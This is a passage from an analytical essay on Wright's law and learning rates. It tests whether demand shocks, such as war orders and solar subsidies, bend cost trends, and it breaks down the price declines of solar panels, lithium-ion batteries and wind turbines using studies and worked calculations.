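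Many plants that had built aircraft almost by hand switched to standard parts and production lines. There is suggestive evidence that high demand encouraged the switch only at plants already short of capacity. Those plants also outsourced about 10% of their production hours in the six months after a rise in demand. The count of hours per aircraft includes subcontracted work, so outsourcing did not artificially lower it. Absenteeism rose less at plants whose employees were already working long hours, which fits accounts of managers trying harder to keep their workers.

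Busy plants may have differed from the rest in other ways. They were older on average, for instance, but the result held when Ilzetzki allowed for age. A larger limitation for estimating production's share of the improvement is that he compares production lines within the same month, which leaves out any improvement that reached every line, including methods that one plant learned from another. The estimate shows that orders raised productivity, but it doesn't measure how much of the industry's total improvement they caused.

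### Current output or accumulated experience?

Lafond and colleagues found that cumulative production mattered and current output hardly did. Ilzetzki found nearly the reverse, with experience having only a very short-lived effect on productivity once he controlled for current output. He does not think this refutes learning by doing, because current and cumulative output move closely together in his data and his instrument predicts current output better than cumulative output. Rapid forgetting could also explain the result.

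Evidence from individual products is mixed. Labour hours for Ford's M-20 armoured car kept falling after output dropped, as they should if accumulated experience matters. Productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when the company scaled production down, which looks more like an effect of current output. However, the switch to a newer bomber complicates the comparison.

Savings that depend on current output would bend a cost trend without the lag that Wright's law implies. The same increase in orders should also bend the trend less in an industry with idle factories, given Ilzetzki's result for busy plants.

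### Solar subsidies that shifted demand

Subsidies can change production in peacetime, as war orders did in wartime. Japan introduced a feed-in tariff (a guaranteed price for solar electricity) after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, and sales of panels rose from a low level. Germany cut its tariff in 2012, and sales there fell even though panels were still getting cheaper. In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) used such differences between countries and over time to study panel makers from 2010 to 2015.

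Gerarden first estimated how sales responded to prices and subsidies in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world. He then inferred the production costs of 15 manufacturers from their market shares, assuming that companies compete by choosing how much to sell, so that a larger share implies a lower cost. Next he related those costs to energy conversion efficiency, the fraction of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. A more efficient panel needs less material for the same power. Finally, he estimated that companies spent about $109 million each time they raised efficiency, and simulated a market without subsidies.

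In a simulation without subsidies, buyers installed 51% less solar capacity over the six years if companies innovated just as much as they did with subsidies, and 78% less if companies could also respond to the smaller market. Expected sales encourage research in solar, as they did in the chemicals that Sinclair and colleagues studied.

The link from efficiency to cost is the weak point. Efficiency gains explain between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs, depending on the statistical specification, and Gerarden used the most cautious estimate in his simulation. Panel prices fell by 75% over the period, so if efficiency explains 3% of the fall, removing every efficiency gain would leave costs less than 10% higher. At his estimated price sensitivities, that would cut sales by at most about a fifth. But going from 51% fewer installations to 78% fewer removes more than half of the remaining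 sales, and it is hard to see how lost efficiency alone could explain that.

The study also doesn't measure Wright's law directly. Cost in the simulation depends on efficiency and input prices, with no term for cumulative production. If companies learned to waste less silicon or run their machines faster by making more panels, the simulation wouldn't include the saving unless efficiency rose too. The 3% to 32% therefore covers only one way demand can affect cost, and the total effect of production remains unknown. Capacity shortages probably contributed little, because companies were producing at full capacity in only 2.2% of the observations.

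### Solar subsidies in Chinese cities

Solar subsidies from Chinese city governments provide more policy changes to compare. For *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) read the texts of solar regulations and identified 78 city subsidies for making panels, installing them or developing better ones. The first began in 2007, and 43 of 358 cities had adopted at least one by 2020.

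Cities that adopted subsidies may already have had promising solar companies, so simply comparing them with other cities would be misleading. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues instead used synthetic difference-in-differences. For each year's adopters, they weighted cities that never adopted a subsidy so that their combined record followed the adopters' record before the policy began, then measured how far the two diverged afterward. This method can't separate the effect of a subsidy from that of a local change that happened at the same time. For the 2007 adopters, there were also only three earlier years to match.

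Subsidies raised solar companies' patenting by about 64%, from 13.1 to 21.5 patents a year in an average city. Revenue, production capacity and exports also rose. Production subsidies increased patents for process improvements, such as ways to reduce errors or adapt a design for mass production. This is evidence that expanding production encouraged cost-cutting work, although the number of patents does not measure how much they reduced costs.

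Subsidies for installing panels had no statistically significant effect on any of the five main measures of a city's solar industry. This is compatible with Gerarden's finding that subsidies to buyers encouraged innovation, because a city that subsidises installation may buy panels made elsewhere, so its own factories may not benefit. In Gerarden's simulation of German subsidies, 86% of the additional solar capacity that resulted from the innovation they induced was outside Germany. Comparing cities is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of buyer subsidies on a traded product.

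To estimate the national effect, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model in which companies compete across cities and learn from each other's innovations. They adjusted it to reproduce the local results and then removed the subsidies. In the model, city subsidies account for 50% of the fall in solar prices. This figure depends on assumptions about trade, competition and the spread of knowledge, which the comparison of cities does not test directly.

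"Half of the fall" also has two possible meanings for a price trend. World panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019. If subsidies caused half of that fall in dollars, the price without them would have dropped to about 55% of its starting level. If they caused half of the fall on a logarithmic scale, it would have dropped to 30%. Subsidies would account for about three-quarters of the trend's logarithmic slope in the first case and half in the second. An estimate of how much a subsidy bends a cost trend must therefore specify the scale.

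### How closely the estimates agree

Lafond and colleagues attribute roughly half of the wartime fall in cost to experience with a product and the rest to everything that comes with time. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in solar prices to Chinese city subsidies and the rest to all other causes, including sales that would have happened anyway. Those sales also add to cumulative production, so production's share of the fall could be larger than the subsidies' share. It could also be smaller, because some cities subsidised innovation as well as production. No city subsidised innovation alone, so comparing cities can't isolate the effect of innovation subsidies. The finding that they are the most cost-effective comes from the paper's model.

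The studies that use shifts in demand agree that more demand can improve productivity or lower costs, but they agree much less on how, or on how much of the total fall in costs it explains. Only Lafond and colleagues directly estimate how the fall divides between cumulative production and time. Their factor of 1.5 is a reasonable first estimate when production growth doubles and there is no better information about the product. However, their results varied widely between products, and some costs barely responded to experience.

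Applying the factor to modern technologies adds more uncertainty. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, and the armed forces made many modifications after delivery. Solar manufacturers kept improving the panel, so their cumulative production includes both repeated copies of a design and new versions of it.

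## Solar, batteries and wind: prices set against deployment

Solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and wind turbines have all become far cheaper as the world installed more of them, but their prices fell faster in some periods than in others. If changes in deployment growth caused those bends, the learning rate should be about the same before and after each one. Cumulative deployment, the total capacity installed or sold up to a given date, stands in for cumulative production here. The implied exponent for a period is the rate at which price fell divided by the growth rate of cumulative deployment, as in Sahal's derivation.

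### Solar panels from 1975 to 2022

Solar companies price panels per watt of power delivered in strong, standardised sunlight. Swanson's law, which is Wright's law applied to solar panels, is the observation that the price per watt falls by about 20% each time cumulative shipments double. Richard Swanson, who founded the panel maker SunPower, had shown such curves at technical conferences for several years before the name appeared, apparently for the first time, in a 2012 *Economist* article.

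*Solar panel price trend* (Rosling, 2023) lists prices in 2021 dollars and cumulative capacity for each year, using data compiled by the research website Our World in Data. The price fell from $115 a watt in 1975 to $0.26 in 2022, while cumulative capacity grew from about half a megawatt to more than a million megawatts. The rates below are calculated from the first and last year of each period.

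| Period | Growth of cumulative capacity per year | Fall in price per year | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1988 | 53% | 17.2% | 26% |
| 1988–2003 | 20% | 4.7% | 17% |
| 2003–2008 | 46% | 2.7% | 5% |
| 2008–2012 | 62% | 30.8% | 41% |
| 2012–2022 | 26% | 12.3% | 32% |

Slower deployment explains most of the bend around 1988. If the exponent had stayed at its earlier value, the drop in deployment growth from 53% to 20% a year would have slowed the annual price fall from 17.2% to 7.8%. The observed fall slowed to 4.7%, so deployment accounts for about three-quarters of the change on a logarithmic scale. The price rose for two years, from $9.85 in 1988 to $10.53 in 1990.

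Deployment growth more than doubled after 2003, but the price barely moved at first. It was $4.11 in 2004, $4.56 in 2007 and $4.15 in 2008. Cumulative capacity grew almost fivefold between 2004 and 2008, which under Swanson's law should have cut the price by 40%, to about $2.50. Faster deployment temporarily kept prices up by causing a shortage of purified silicon, which panel makers bought from an industry that had grown up to supply chipmakers. Subsidised demand, especially in Germany, outgrew the capacity of silicon plants, and new plants took years to build.

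Once new silicon plants opened, the price fell by 77% in four years. The learning rates of 5% during the shortage and 41% during the plunge are both poor measures of how quickly panels were becoming cheaper to make. Across both periods, from 2003 to 2012, the rate was 25%.

### How much of the steepening deployment explains

A comparison of 1988–2003 with 2003–2022 avoids splitting the shortage from the plunge. In the later period cumulative capacity grew by 38% a year and the price fell by 14.3% a year, compared with 20% and 4.7% in the earlier one. With a constant exponent b, the share of the steepening that deployment growth explains is

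share = b × (g₂ − g₁) / (r₂ − r₁)

Here g is the logarithmic growth rate of cumulative capacity, which rose from 0.184 before the bend (1) to 0.324 after it (2), and r is the logarithmic rate of price decline, which rose from 0.049 to 0.154. The exponent for 1988–2003 is 0.263, so faster deployment explains 0.263 × 0.140 / 0.105, or about 35%, of the increase in the rate of price decline.

The answer depends on which years supply the exponent:

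| Exponent from | Learning rate | Predicted annual fall, 2003–2022 | Share of steepening explained | Predicted price in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2003 | 17% | 8.2% | 35% | $0.94 |
| Swanson's law | 20% | 9.9% | 43% | $0.66 |
| 1975–2003 | 23% | 11.7% | 51% | $0.45 |
| Actual | | 14.3% | | $0.26 |

The 1975–2003 exponent is probably the best of these, because it uses all the data from before the bend and gives less weight to one slow stretch. With that exponent, faster deployment would explain about half of the steepening. Moving the dividing year to 2008 would reduce the share to 9%, but that comparison puts the shortage in the slow period and the whole recovery in the fast one.

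A constant exogenous time trend can't explain the rest, because the experience curve became steeper rather than flatter. Either technical returns rose, exogenous progress sped up, or something other than production cost pushed the price down. Cheaper panels may also have caused some of the growth in deployment.

Shrinking profit margins could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If production costs had followed the 1975–2003 exponent and sellers made no profit in 2022, sellers in 2003 would have had to charge about 76% more than their costs for the price to fall as far as it did.

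According to Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), the price record joins three sources, with changes in 2004 and 2010. Since 2010 it has followed benchmark prices for panels sold in Europe, and until late 2013 the benchmark was for thin-film panels, a minority technology. The first change of source coincides with the bend but did not create the steepening, since the annual fall is 14.3% whether the fast period starts in 2003 or 2004. The exact timing of the plunge after 2008 is less certain.

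For solar, then, replacing time with cumulative deployment removes most of the bend around 1988 and perhaps half of the one after 2003.

### The solar glut of the mid-2020s

Demand for panels kept growing quickly after 2022, but manufacturers expanded their factories even faster. IEA PVPS (2025), the International Energy Agency's photovoltaic programme, reports that installations rose from 465 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) in 2023 to 601 GW in 2024, and that "extreme" overcapacity in panel manufacturing began in 2023. By the end of 2025 factories could make about 1,460 GW of panels a year. They shipped 706 GW, according to ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap by manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes.

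With half the world's panel factories idle, sellers cut prices sharply. The average spot price was 9 cents a watt at the end of 2025, compared with 26 cents for the European benchmark in 2022. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but different definitions alone can't explain so large a gap. Part of the fall was a transfer from manufacturers to customers, which lasts only until enough factories close or demand catches up.

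The price rose by about 9% during 2025, which ITRPV attributes to new market regulation in China. Cumulative shipments grew by 29% that year, which should have lowered the price by about 10% at the roadmap's learning rate of 26% for 1976–2025. Annual shipments barely grew, from 703 GW in 2024 to 706 GW in 2025. If they stayed at that level for another year, the cumulative total would grow by only 22%, and Wright's law would predict a slower decline in cost.

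The roadmap also gives a learning rate of 40.8% for 2006–2025. This does not prove that solar technology had begun to improve much faster, because the period begins during the silicon shortage, when panels were unusually expensive, and ends during a glut, when they were unusually cheap. Even in Rosling's data, which stop before the glut, moving the first year from 2003 to 2006 raises the learning rate from 28% to 32%.

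Starting the count of panels late distorts the rate in the other direction. The 2.2 GW installed before 2004 was only 0.2% of the capacity in place by 2022, but leaving it out adds almost two doublings to the record and lowers the learning rate for 2004–2022 from 28% to 24%.

A watt of solar capacity also produces more electricity than it used to. A solar plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’* reports that the global average rose from 15% in 2010 to 17.4% in 2024, partly because of mounts that turn to follow the sun and panels that collect light on both sides. The average watt therefore yielded 16% more electricity. Measuring price per unit of electricity instead of per watt would add about one percentage point a year to the decline.

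An analyst could report negative, slow or no learning from solar deployment in 2025, depending on which measure they used. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that panels became more expensive, while the installed cost of a large solar plant fell by 6% to $667 per kilowatt. The lifetime cost of solar electricity stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* explains that higher financing costs and slightly lower capacity factors offset the lower installed cost.

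### Learning rates that changed during deployment programmes

Some other energy technologies also have experience curves that steepen, as solar's does. Wei, Smith and Sohn (2017), in *Non-constant learning rates in retrospective experience curve analyses*, studied six technologies in the United States. Four were types of fluorescent lighting or ballasts, the devices that regulate a lamp's current. The others were stationary fuel cells and complete solar systems for homes. The team fitted each experience curve with straight segments and compared the bends with a timeline of efficiency standards, subsidies and other programmes that encouraged people to use the technology.

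All the curves except the one for fuel cells bent downwards, which means the learning rate rose. Wei and colleagues found that these increases correlated strongly with deployment programmes, and they believe the programmes contributed to each increase.

Faster deployment alone would not have changed the slope, so something else must have changed it. For example, a large guaranteed market might encourage research or bring in competitors, and an efficiency standard might push out expensive small producers. Subsidies could then affect the price trend over time both by speeding up deployment and by raising the learning rate. An analyst who held the learning rate fixed would miss the second effect.

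The evidence that the programmes caused the change is weaker. Their earlier report under the same title covered eight technologies, all with a known history of federal and state programmes, so there is no comparison group of similar products without such programmes. Governments may also start programmes when they expect a technology to improve. A simultaneous price war or change in the mix of products sold would also bend the curve. Where the price depends on imported parts, as in residential solar, American deployment may be the wrong quantity to plot it against.

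### Batteries: from electronics to vehicles

Estimates of how quickly lithium-ion batteries became cheaper used to range from a learning rate of 14% to one of 30%. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020; final version 2021) traced the disagreement mainly to the data. They collected 25 price series for cells, the basic units of a battery, and combined the more reliable ones into one series for all cells and another for cylindrical cells. The price per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity had fallen by about 97% since the first commercial cells in 1991.

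From 1992 to 2016 the price fell by 13.1% a year for all cells and 13.3% for cylindrical ones. The learning rate depends on what the cumulative total counts:

| Price of | Cumulative total of | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | Energy capacity of all cells | 18.9% |
| All cells | Number of all cells | 20.4% |
| Cylindrical cells | Energy capacity of all cells | 20.1% |
| Cylindrical cells | Number of all cells | 21.7% |
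| Cylindrical cells | Number of cylindrical cells | 24.0% |

Counting energy capacity gives a lower rate because cells came to hold more energy, so cumulative capacity grew faster than the cumulative number of cells. Ziegler and Trancik argue that energy per cell is better seen as a result of progress than as a cause of it.

Prices for the two groups fell almost equally fast, although the learning rates imply that the cumulative number of all cells grew by about 53% a year and that of cylindrical cells by about 43%. If prices in each group had depended only on that group's own cumulative production, with an exponent of 0.329, cylindrical cells would have become cheaper by 11.2% a year instead of 13.3%. The most likely reason for the difference is that makers of cylindrical cells also benefited from materials and methods developed for other shapes, but a time trend shared by both groups would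 have had the same effect.

Estimated learning rates also depend on the years chosen. Ziegler and Trancik estimated a rate for every interval of at least seven years between 1991 and 2016. The estimates varied more across short intervals than long ones, but the average rate did not clearly rise or fall as they used more recent data. There is no good evidence that technical returns changed over this period.

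Electric vehicles then became the main market. Japanese government statistics have separated vehicle cells from other cells since 2012. The price of vehicle cells fell considerably faster than most other battery prices between 2012 and 2015, then more gradually. Vehicle cells were a new product, so each year of production could add a large proportion to their small cumulative total, even though manufacturers had been making lithium-ion cells for two decades.

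For batteries as a whole, the trend over time steepened only slightly. Our World in Data's *The price of batteries has declined by 97%* puts the price of a kilowatt-hour of cells at $7,500 in 1991 and $181 in 2018, with half of the price in 2014 gone by 2018. The price therefore fell by 12% a year before 2014 and 16% a year afterwards. Vehicles need complete packs, which combine many cells with a casing and electronics. A chart by McKerracher, of the research company BloombergNEF, shows that pack prices also fell by 16% a year, from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025.

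Faster growth in deployment doesn't seem to explain even this small change. At the 18.9% learning rate, a price fall of 16% a year would require cumulative capacity to grow by 78% a year, compared with the 59% implied for 1992–2016. Growth more likely slowed. Buyers took about 78 GWh of lithium-ion cells of all kinds in 2016. Vehicles alone used more than 930 GWh in the first ten months of 2025, according to EVMagz. Even a total market of 2,200 GWh in 2025, about twice the vehicle market, would mean annual growth of only 45% since 2016. Batteries for cars added far more capacity than batteries for laptops ever had, but they didn't raise the percentage growth rate, which is what matters under Wright's law.

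The recent price decline therefore probably looks steeper than the earlier one when plotted against the cumulative capacity of all lithium-ion cells. Counting only batteries for vehicles and power grids could reverse that result, because their cumulative capacity was close to zero in 2010 and has since doubled many more times than the total for all cells. Which total to use depends on how much vehicle battery factories gained from twenty years of making cells for electronics. Prices of cylindrical and other cells have fallen similarly, which suggests that knowledge spreads between products and favours counting all cells.

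Battery prices rose in 2022 for the only time in BloombergNEF's survey, to about $151 per kilowatt-hour for an average pack. Vehicle makers' rapidly growing demand for lithium had sharply raised its price, as growing demand had done in the silicon shortage. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) reports that the average pack price then fell to $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024. It reached $108 in 2025. After inflation, prices fell 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, an average of about 14% a year. That is close to the earlier pace, so the 2022 rise was a temporary departure from the trend and not a bend in it.

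Metals became more expensive again in 2025, but this time pack prices still fell. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) credits excess factory capacity in China, fierce competition, and a shift to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt. Long-term contracts and hedging also protected buyers. Packs for stationary storage fell by 45% in one year, to $70 per kilowatt-hour. Cumulative production can't have grown nearly enough to explain that drop.

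The shift to cheaper chemistry lowers the average price even if no battery becomes cheaper. Lithium iron phosphate packs averaged $81 in 2025, while packs containing nickel, manganese and cobalt averaged $128. If a market moved from using only the more expensive type to using equal amounts of both, its average price would fall by 18%. This is a real saving for a buyer who needs only to store electricity, but it may not be for a carmaker, because the cheaper chemistry stores less energy in a given space.

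Price per kilowatt-hour understates past progress in batteries because it leaves out energy density, the energy stored per litre, which matters in phones and cars. When Ziegler and Trancik included density in their measure of what a battery provides, their estimates for 1992 to 2016 rose from 13% to 17% for annual improvement and from 20% to 27% for the learning rate. Grid batteries can be bulky, so their makers can give up density for a lower price. A growing share of grid batteries could therefore make prices fall faster even if the technology improved no faster than before.

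### Wind: a rise that deployment can't explain

Wind turbine prices have changed direction in ways that cumulative deployment doesn't explain. The price per kilowatt of turbines sold in the United States fell during the 1990s, roughly doubled between 2002 and 2008, and then fell by about half over the following decade. World wind capacity grew from about 31 GW to 121 GW between 2002 and 2008, almost two doublings, so turbines should have become about 25% cheaper at the exponent of 0.210 that Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues estimated from prices up to 2004.

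Steel, copper and other materials had become more expensive, and manufacturers with full order books could charge more. Turbines also became larger, which makes price per kilowatt of capacity a poor measure of value. A turbine's capacity is the maximum output of its generator. Longer blades on the same generator raise the price but also produce more electricity in light winds. If longer blades made a turbine 20% more expensive per kilowatt and raised its annual output by 30%, its price per unit of electricity would fall by about 8%.

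The lifetime cost of electricity, which includes this gain, fell between 2010 and 2025 by 89% for solar, 71% for onshore wind and 63% for offshore wind, according to North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*, which draws on IRENA's data. Solar capacity grew from 41 GW in 2010 (IEA PVPS, 2026) to 2,844 GW at the end of 2025 (ITRPV). Wind capacity grew from about 200 GW to roughly 1,300 GW, including 165 GW added in 2025 (GWEC, *Global Wind Report 2026*, 2026). About 90 GW of wind capacity is offshore.

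| Electricity from | Growth of cumulative capacity per year | Fall in electricity cost per year | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 33% | 13.7% | 30% |
| Onshore wind | 13% | 7.9% | 37% |
| Offshore wind | 25% | 6.4% | 18% |

Onshore wind has the highest learning rate here, at 37%, and the slowest growth in deployment. Its record starts in 2010, soon after turbine prices peaked, so part of the later fall only reversed the earlier rise. Because deployment grew slowly, other savings of about 5.5% a year would be enough to produce the 37% rate even if the true exponent was still 0.210. Cheaper materials, lower interest rates for much of the period and better turbine designs could all have contributed to those savings.

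Changes in deployment growth don't explain the bend in wind prices. Cumulative wind capacity grew by about 25% a year between 2002 and 2008, when turbine prices rose, and by about half that rate after 2010, when costs fell. Under Wright's law, costs should have fallen more slowly in the later period. A plot of price against cumulative capacity still has a hump.

The average installed cost of onshore wind worldwide was $1,041 per kilowatt in 2024, according to IRENA (2025), and fell to $976 in 2025. In the United States, however, wind electricity prices have "drifted higher in recent years", as Ryan Wiser says in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Report Highlights Advancements in Wind Technology and Supply Chains*. Average prices in new American wind contracts reached $79.40 per megawatt-hour in early 2026, almost 24% more than a year earlier, according to Windtech International.

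China accounts for part of this difference, because it built about three-quarters of the world's new wind capacity in 2025 and its projects dominate the global average. If costs stayed at $800 per kilowatt in China and $1,500 elsewhere, the average would fall from $1,150 to $975 as China's share rose from half to three-quarters. This fall would appear as learning on an experience curve. Outside China, Bond-Smith (2026) of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie describes several years of cost inflation followed by the first turbine cost reductions this decade, which came from falling prices in European tenders.

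Offshore developers suffered more from the inflation. In 2023 the Swedish company Vattenfall stopped work on a large British project after its costs rose by about 40%, and no offshore developer bid in that year's British auction for electricity contracts. Offshore farms are especially vulnerable to higher interest rates because developers spend most of the money on construction, before they sell any electricity. Repaying a loan over 25 years takes 34% more each year at 7% interest than at 4%, regardless of any change in the technology.

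By 2025 the worldwide cost of electricity from offshore wind was falling again, by 3% to $78 per megawatt-hour, although installed costs did not change. American estimates remained much higher, at $117 for turbines fixed to the seabed. Plotting cost against cumulative capacity doesn't remove the earlier rise either, because developers kept adding offshore capacity throughout. Higher costs for materials and finance are the better explanation, and both can reverse without any change in how much manufacturers have learned.

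## Engineering accounts of where the savings came from

Engineering accounts trace savings to changes in the product or the factory. Price records don't show these changes, though they can show how much of a bend faster deployment could explain. An analyst writes the cost of a product as a formula with measurable variables, such as the amount of silicon in a solar panel and the price of silicon, finds their values at two dates, and calculates how much each variable contributed to the change in cost.

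### How to divide a saving

Suppose a square metre of solar panel costs $240 to make and delivers 100 watts, or $2.40 a watt. Some years later it costs $120 and delivers 150 watts, or $0.80 a watt. Two changes produced the saving of $1.60, and their shares depend on the rule for dividing it:

| Rule | Cheaper manufacture | Higher output |
|---|---|---|
| Change manufacturing cost first | $1.20 (75%) | $0.40 (25%) |
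| Change output first | $0.80 (50%) | $0.80 (50%) |
| Divide by logarithms | $1.01 (63%) | $0.59 (37%) |

Halving the manufacturing cost of a panel saves $1.20 a watt if it comes first, but only $0.80 if higher panel output has already cut the cost from $2.40 to $1.60 a watt. The logarithmic rule gives the same share in either order. Cost per watt fell by a factor of three, and cheaper manufacture contributed a factor of two, so its share is ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%.

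Most products have several cost components, and a variable may affect only some of them. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, calculate each variable's effect on each component and add up the results:

saving = average size of the component × ln(factor by which the variable alone shrank it)

The average here is the logarithmic mean, which is the fall in the cost component divided by the fall in its logarithm. For example, the efficiency of a typical panel rose from 8% in 1980 to 13% in 2001, which alone would shrink each cost component by a factor of 13/8. The logarithm of that factor is 0.486. Silicon, other materials and factory costs had logarithmic means of $3.48, $3.91 and $4.94 a watt, so higher efficiency accounted for about $6 of the $25 fall in cost. With ordinary averages, the savings from all the variables would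 add up to about 140% of the actual fall.

### Solar panels

*How well does Learning-by-doing Explain Cost Reductions...?* (Nemet, 2006) is an early account of this kind for solar panels, using prices in place of costs. The price fell by two-thirds between 1975 and 1979, and Nemet's seven variables explained less than half of the fall. Most of the rest probably came from a change in customers. Satellite builders paid 2.5 times as much per watt as buyers who used the panels on the ground, and the latter's share of the market grew from 4% in 1974 to 64% in 1979. Nemet calculates that this shift accounts for $22 of the $28 a watt that his variables left unexplained.

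The formula did much better for 1980 to 2001, when only 5% of the fall remained unexplained. Larger plants accounted for 43%, higher efficiency for 30% and cheaper silicon for 12%. Nemet then asked how much learning from experience had contributed to each:

- Plants grew because companies expected demand and could raise money. Mitsubishi Electric went from almost no production in 1997 to 12 megawatts in 2000, and the German company Q-Cells expanded from 12 to 50 megawatts within two years of making its first cells.
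- Commercial manufacturers achieved only six of the 16 advances in record laboratory efficiency after 1980. Government and university programmes achieved the other ten.
- Silicon became cheaper thanks to the chip industry. Solar companies bought less than 15% of the world's purified silicon.

Nemet saw a larger role for learning in some variables, such as fewer rejected cells and bigger wafers (the thin slices of silicon from which manufacturers make cells), but these accounted for only about 10% of the fall in cost. Learning's share could be higher, because experience may also have helped companies turn laboratory cells into reliable commercial panels.

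Kavlak and colleagues attribute just 8% of the fall over the same years to plant size. Nemet's figure is 43%, and the averaging rule can't explain so large a gap. He started from a typical plant of 125 kilowatts a year, while they started from one of 1,000. He also let plant size reduce every cost, whereas they applied it only to labour, equipment, electricity and maintenance. He measured plant size in watts, so part of the gain in efficiency also counted as growth in plant size. They measured it in panels to avoid counting the same saving twice.

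Their account continues to 2012:

| Variable | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cost of materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Silicon used per wafer area | 15% | 8% |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% |
| Yield (share of output that passes inspection) | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

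Plant size went from a minor cause of the savings to the largest one. A typical plant could make 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012.

Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each variable to a broader cause. They counted a change as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came from repeated routine manufacturing. Over the whole period, research accounted for 59% of the fall in cost, economies of scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%. After 2001, economies of scale contributed roughly as much as research.

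Learning's 7% share consists entirely of improvements in yield and depends heavily on how learning is defined. If half of the savings from larger wafers and lower silicon use also came from routine manufacturing, the share would be about 20%. Solving a production problem on an experimental line also involves learning, but here it counts as research.

### Lithium-ion batteries

*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) applied the same method to batteries. It compared cylindrical cells of the same standard size from the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The estimated cost fell from $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour.

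The largest share of the savings, 38%, came from fitting more charge into the cell. The charge capacity of its cathode, the positive electrode, rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours, which spread the cost of the casing and the factory over more energy. Cheaper cathode materials contributed 18%. Lower factory costs contributed 14%, about half of it because typical plant capacity grew from 27 million to 120 million cells a year.

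| Product and period | Research | Scale | Learning by doing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, 1980–2001 | 61% | 19% | 7% | 13% |
| Solar panels, 2001–2012 | 43% | 47% | 7% | 4% |
| Battery cells, late 1990s to early 2010s | 54% | 30% | 2% | 14% |

The solar rows are calculated from the dollar savings that Kavlak and colleagues report. For batteries, chemistry and materials science accounted for more than 90% of the savings attributed to research. Ziegler told MIT News that research remained the biggest contributor even though the study period began about five years after the first commercial sales.

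Learning by doing again covers little more than better yields, and the data on yields were poor. Japanese companies made most of the early cells and closely combined research with production, so the boundary between the two is especially uncertain. The causes of falling material prices are also hard to separate, so Ziegler and colleagues divided the saving on the main electrode materials equally among research, scale and other causes. When they tried other divisions, research nearly always remained the largest contributor.

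This account leaves out much of the early fall in price. The average cell sold for $2,140 per kilowatt-hour between 1995 and 2000, far above the estimated cost of $810. Part of the gap may arise because most of the cost data date from closer to 2000, when the average price was $990.

### Wind turbines

Savings in wind power are harder to account for because the product changed. Solar panels stayed at around one square metre for three decades. Nemet notes that wind turbines grew almost a hundredfold over the same period. Larger rotors sweep more air and taller towers reach stronger winds. Berkeley Lab's *Direction and Rate of Technological Change* explains that such turbines can produce more power from the same or weaker wind resources.

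Because a larger rotor can raise the cost per kilowatt of capacity while making electricity cheaper, Bolinger, Wiser and O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *Levelized cost-based learning analysis of utility-scale wind and solar*, measure cost per unit of electricity:

cost of electricity = (construction cost × annual financing and tax factors + running costs) / annual output

In the United States, the average cost of wind power fell from $440 per megawatt-hour in 1982–1984 to $32 in 2020. Bolinger and colleagues removed the effects of outside factors such as interest rates, steel prices, exchange rates and differences in windiness. This lowered the learning rate from 18% to 15%, so those factors accounted for about a fifth of the experience curve's slope. NREL, an American government energy laboratory, attributes the fall in cost of more than 60% since 1998 to higher output per unit of capacity, better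 controls, and cheaper installation and maintenance.

Estimates of why wind turbines became cheaper vary. Nemet cites a 2003 study by Madsen and colleagues that attributed 60% of the fall in turbine costs to scale. *Wind turbine cost reduction* (2020) covers onshore turbines from 2005 to 2017 and attributes half of the fall to "learning-by-deployment". That figure isn't comparable with the 7% for solar or the 2% for batteries, because the 2020 study has no separate category for economies of scale. The study also measures cost per kilowatt, so it leaves out the extra electricity from larger rotors.

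Offshore developers have another reason to prefer large turbines, which is that they need fewer foundations. A 500-megawatt wind farm needs 125 turbines of 4 megawatts but only 84 of 6 megawatts. The Crown Estate (2012), which manages the seabed around much of Britain, forecast that this increase in size would bring the largest technical saving of the decade.

### From a boom in orders to a bend in costs

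The solar account shows how production growth could bend a cost trend without much learning on the factory floor. In Kavlak and colleagues' data, panel costs fell by 8.9% a year from 1980 to 2001 and by 11.4% a year from 2001 to 2012. The number of panels a typical plant could make grew by 8% a year in the first period and 40% a year in the second.

If each variable's share of the logarithmic fall in cost matches its share of the dollar fall in each period, larger plants reduced cost by 0.8% a year before 2001 and 4.3% a year afterwards. The combined contribution of everything else slowed slightly, from 8.2% to 7.4% a year. Faster growth in plant size would then explain the whole bend, with the return on each doubling of plant size unchanged.

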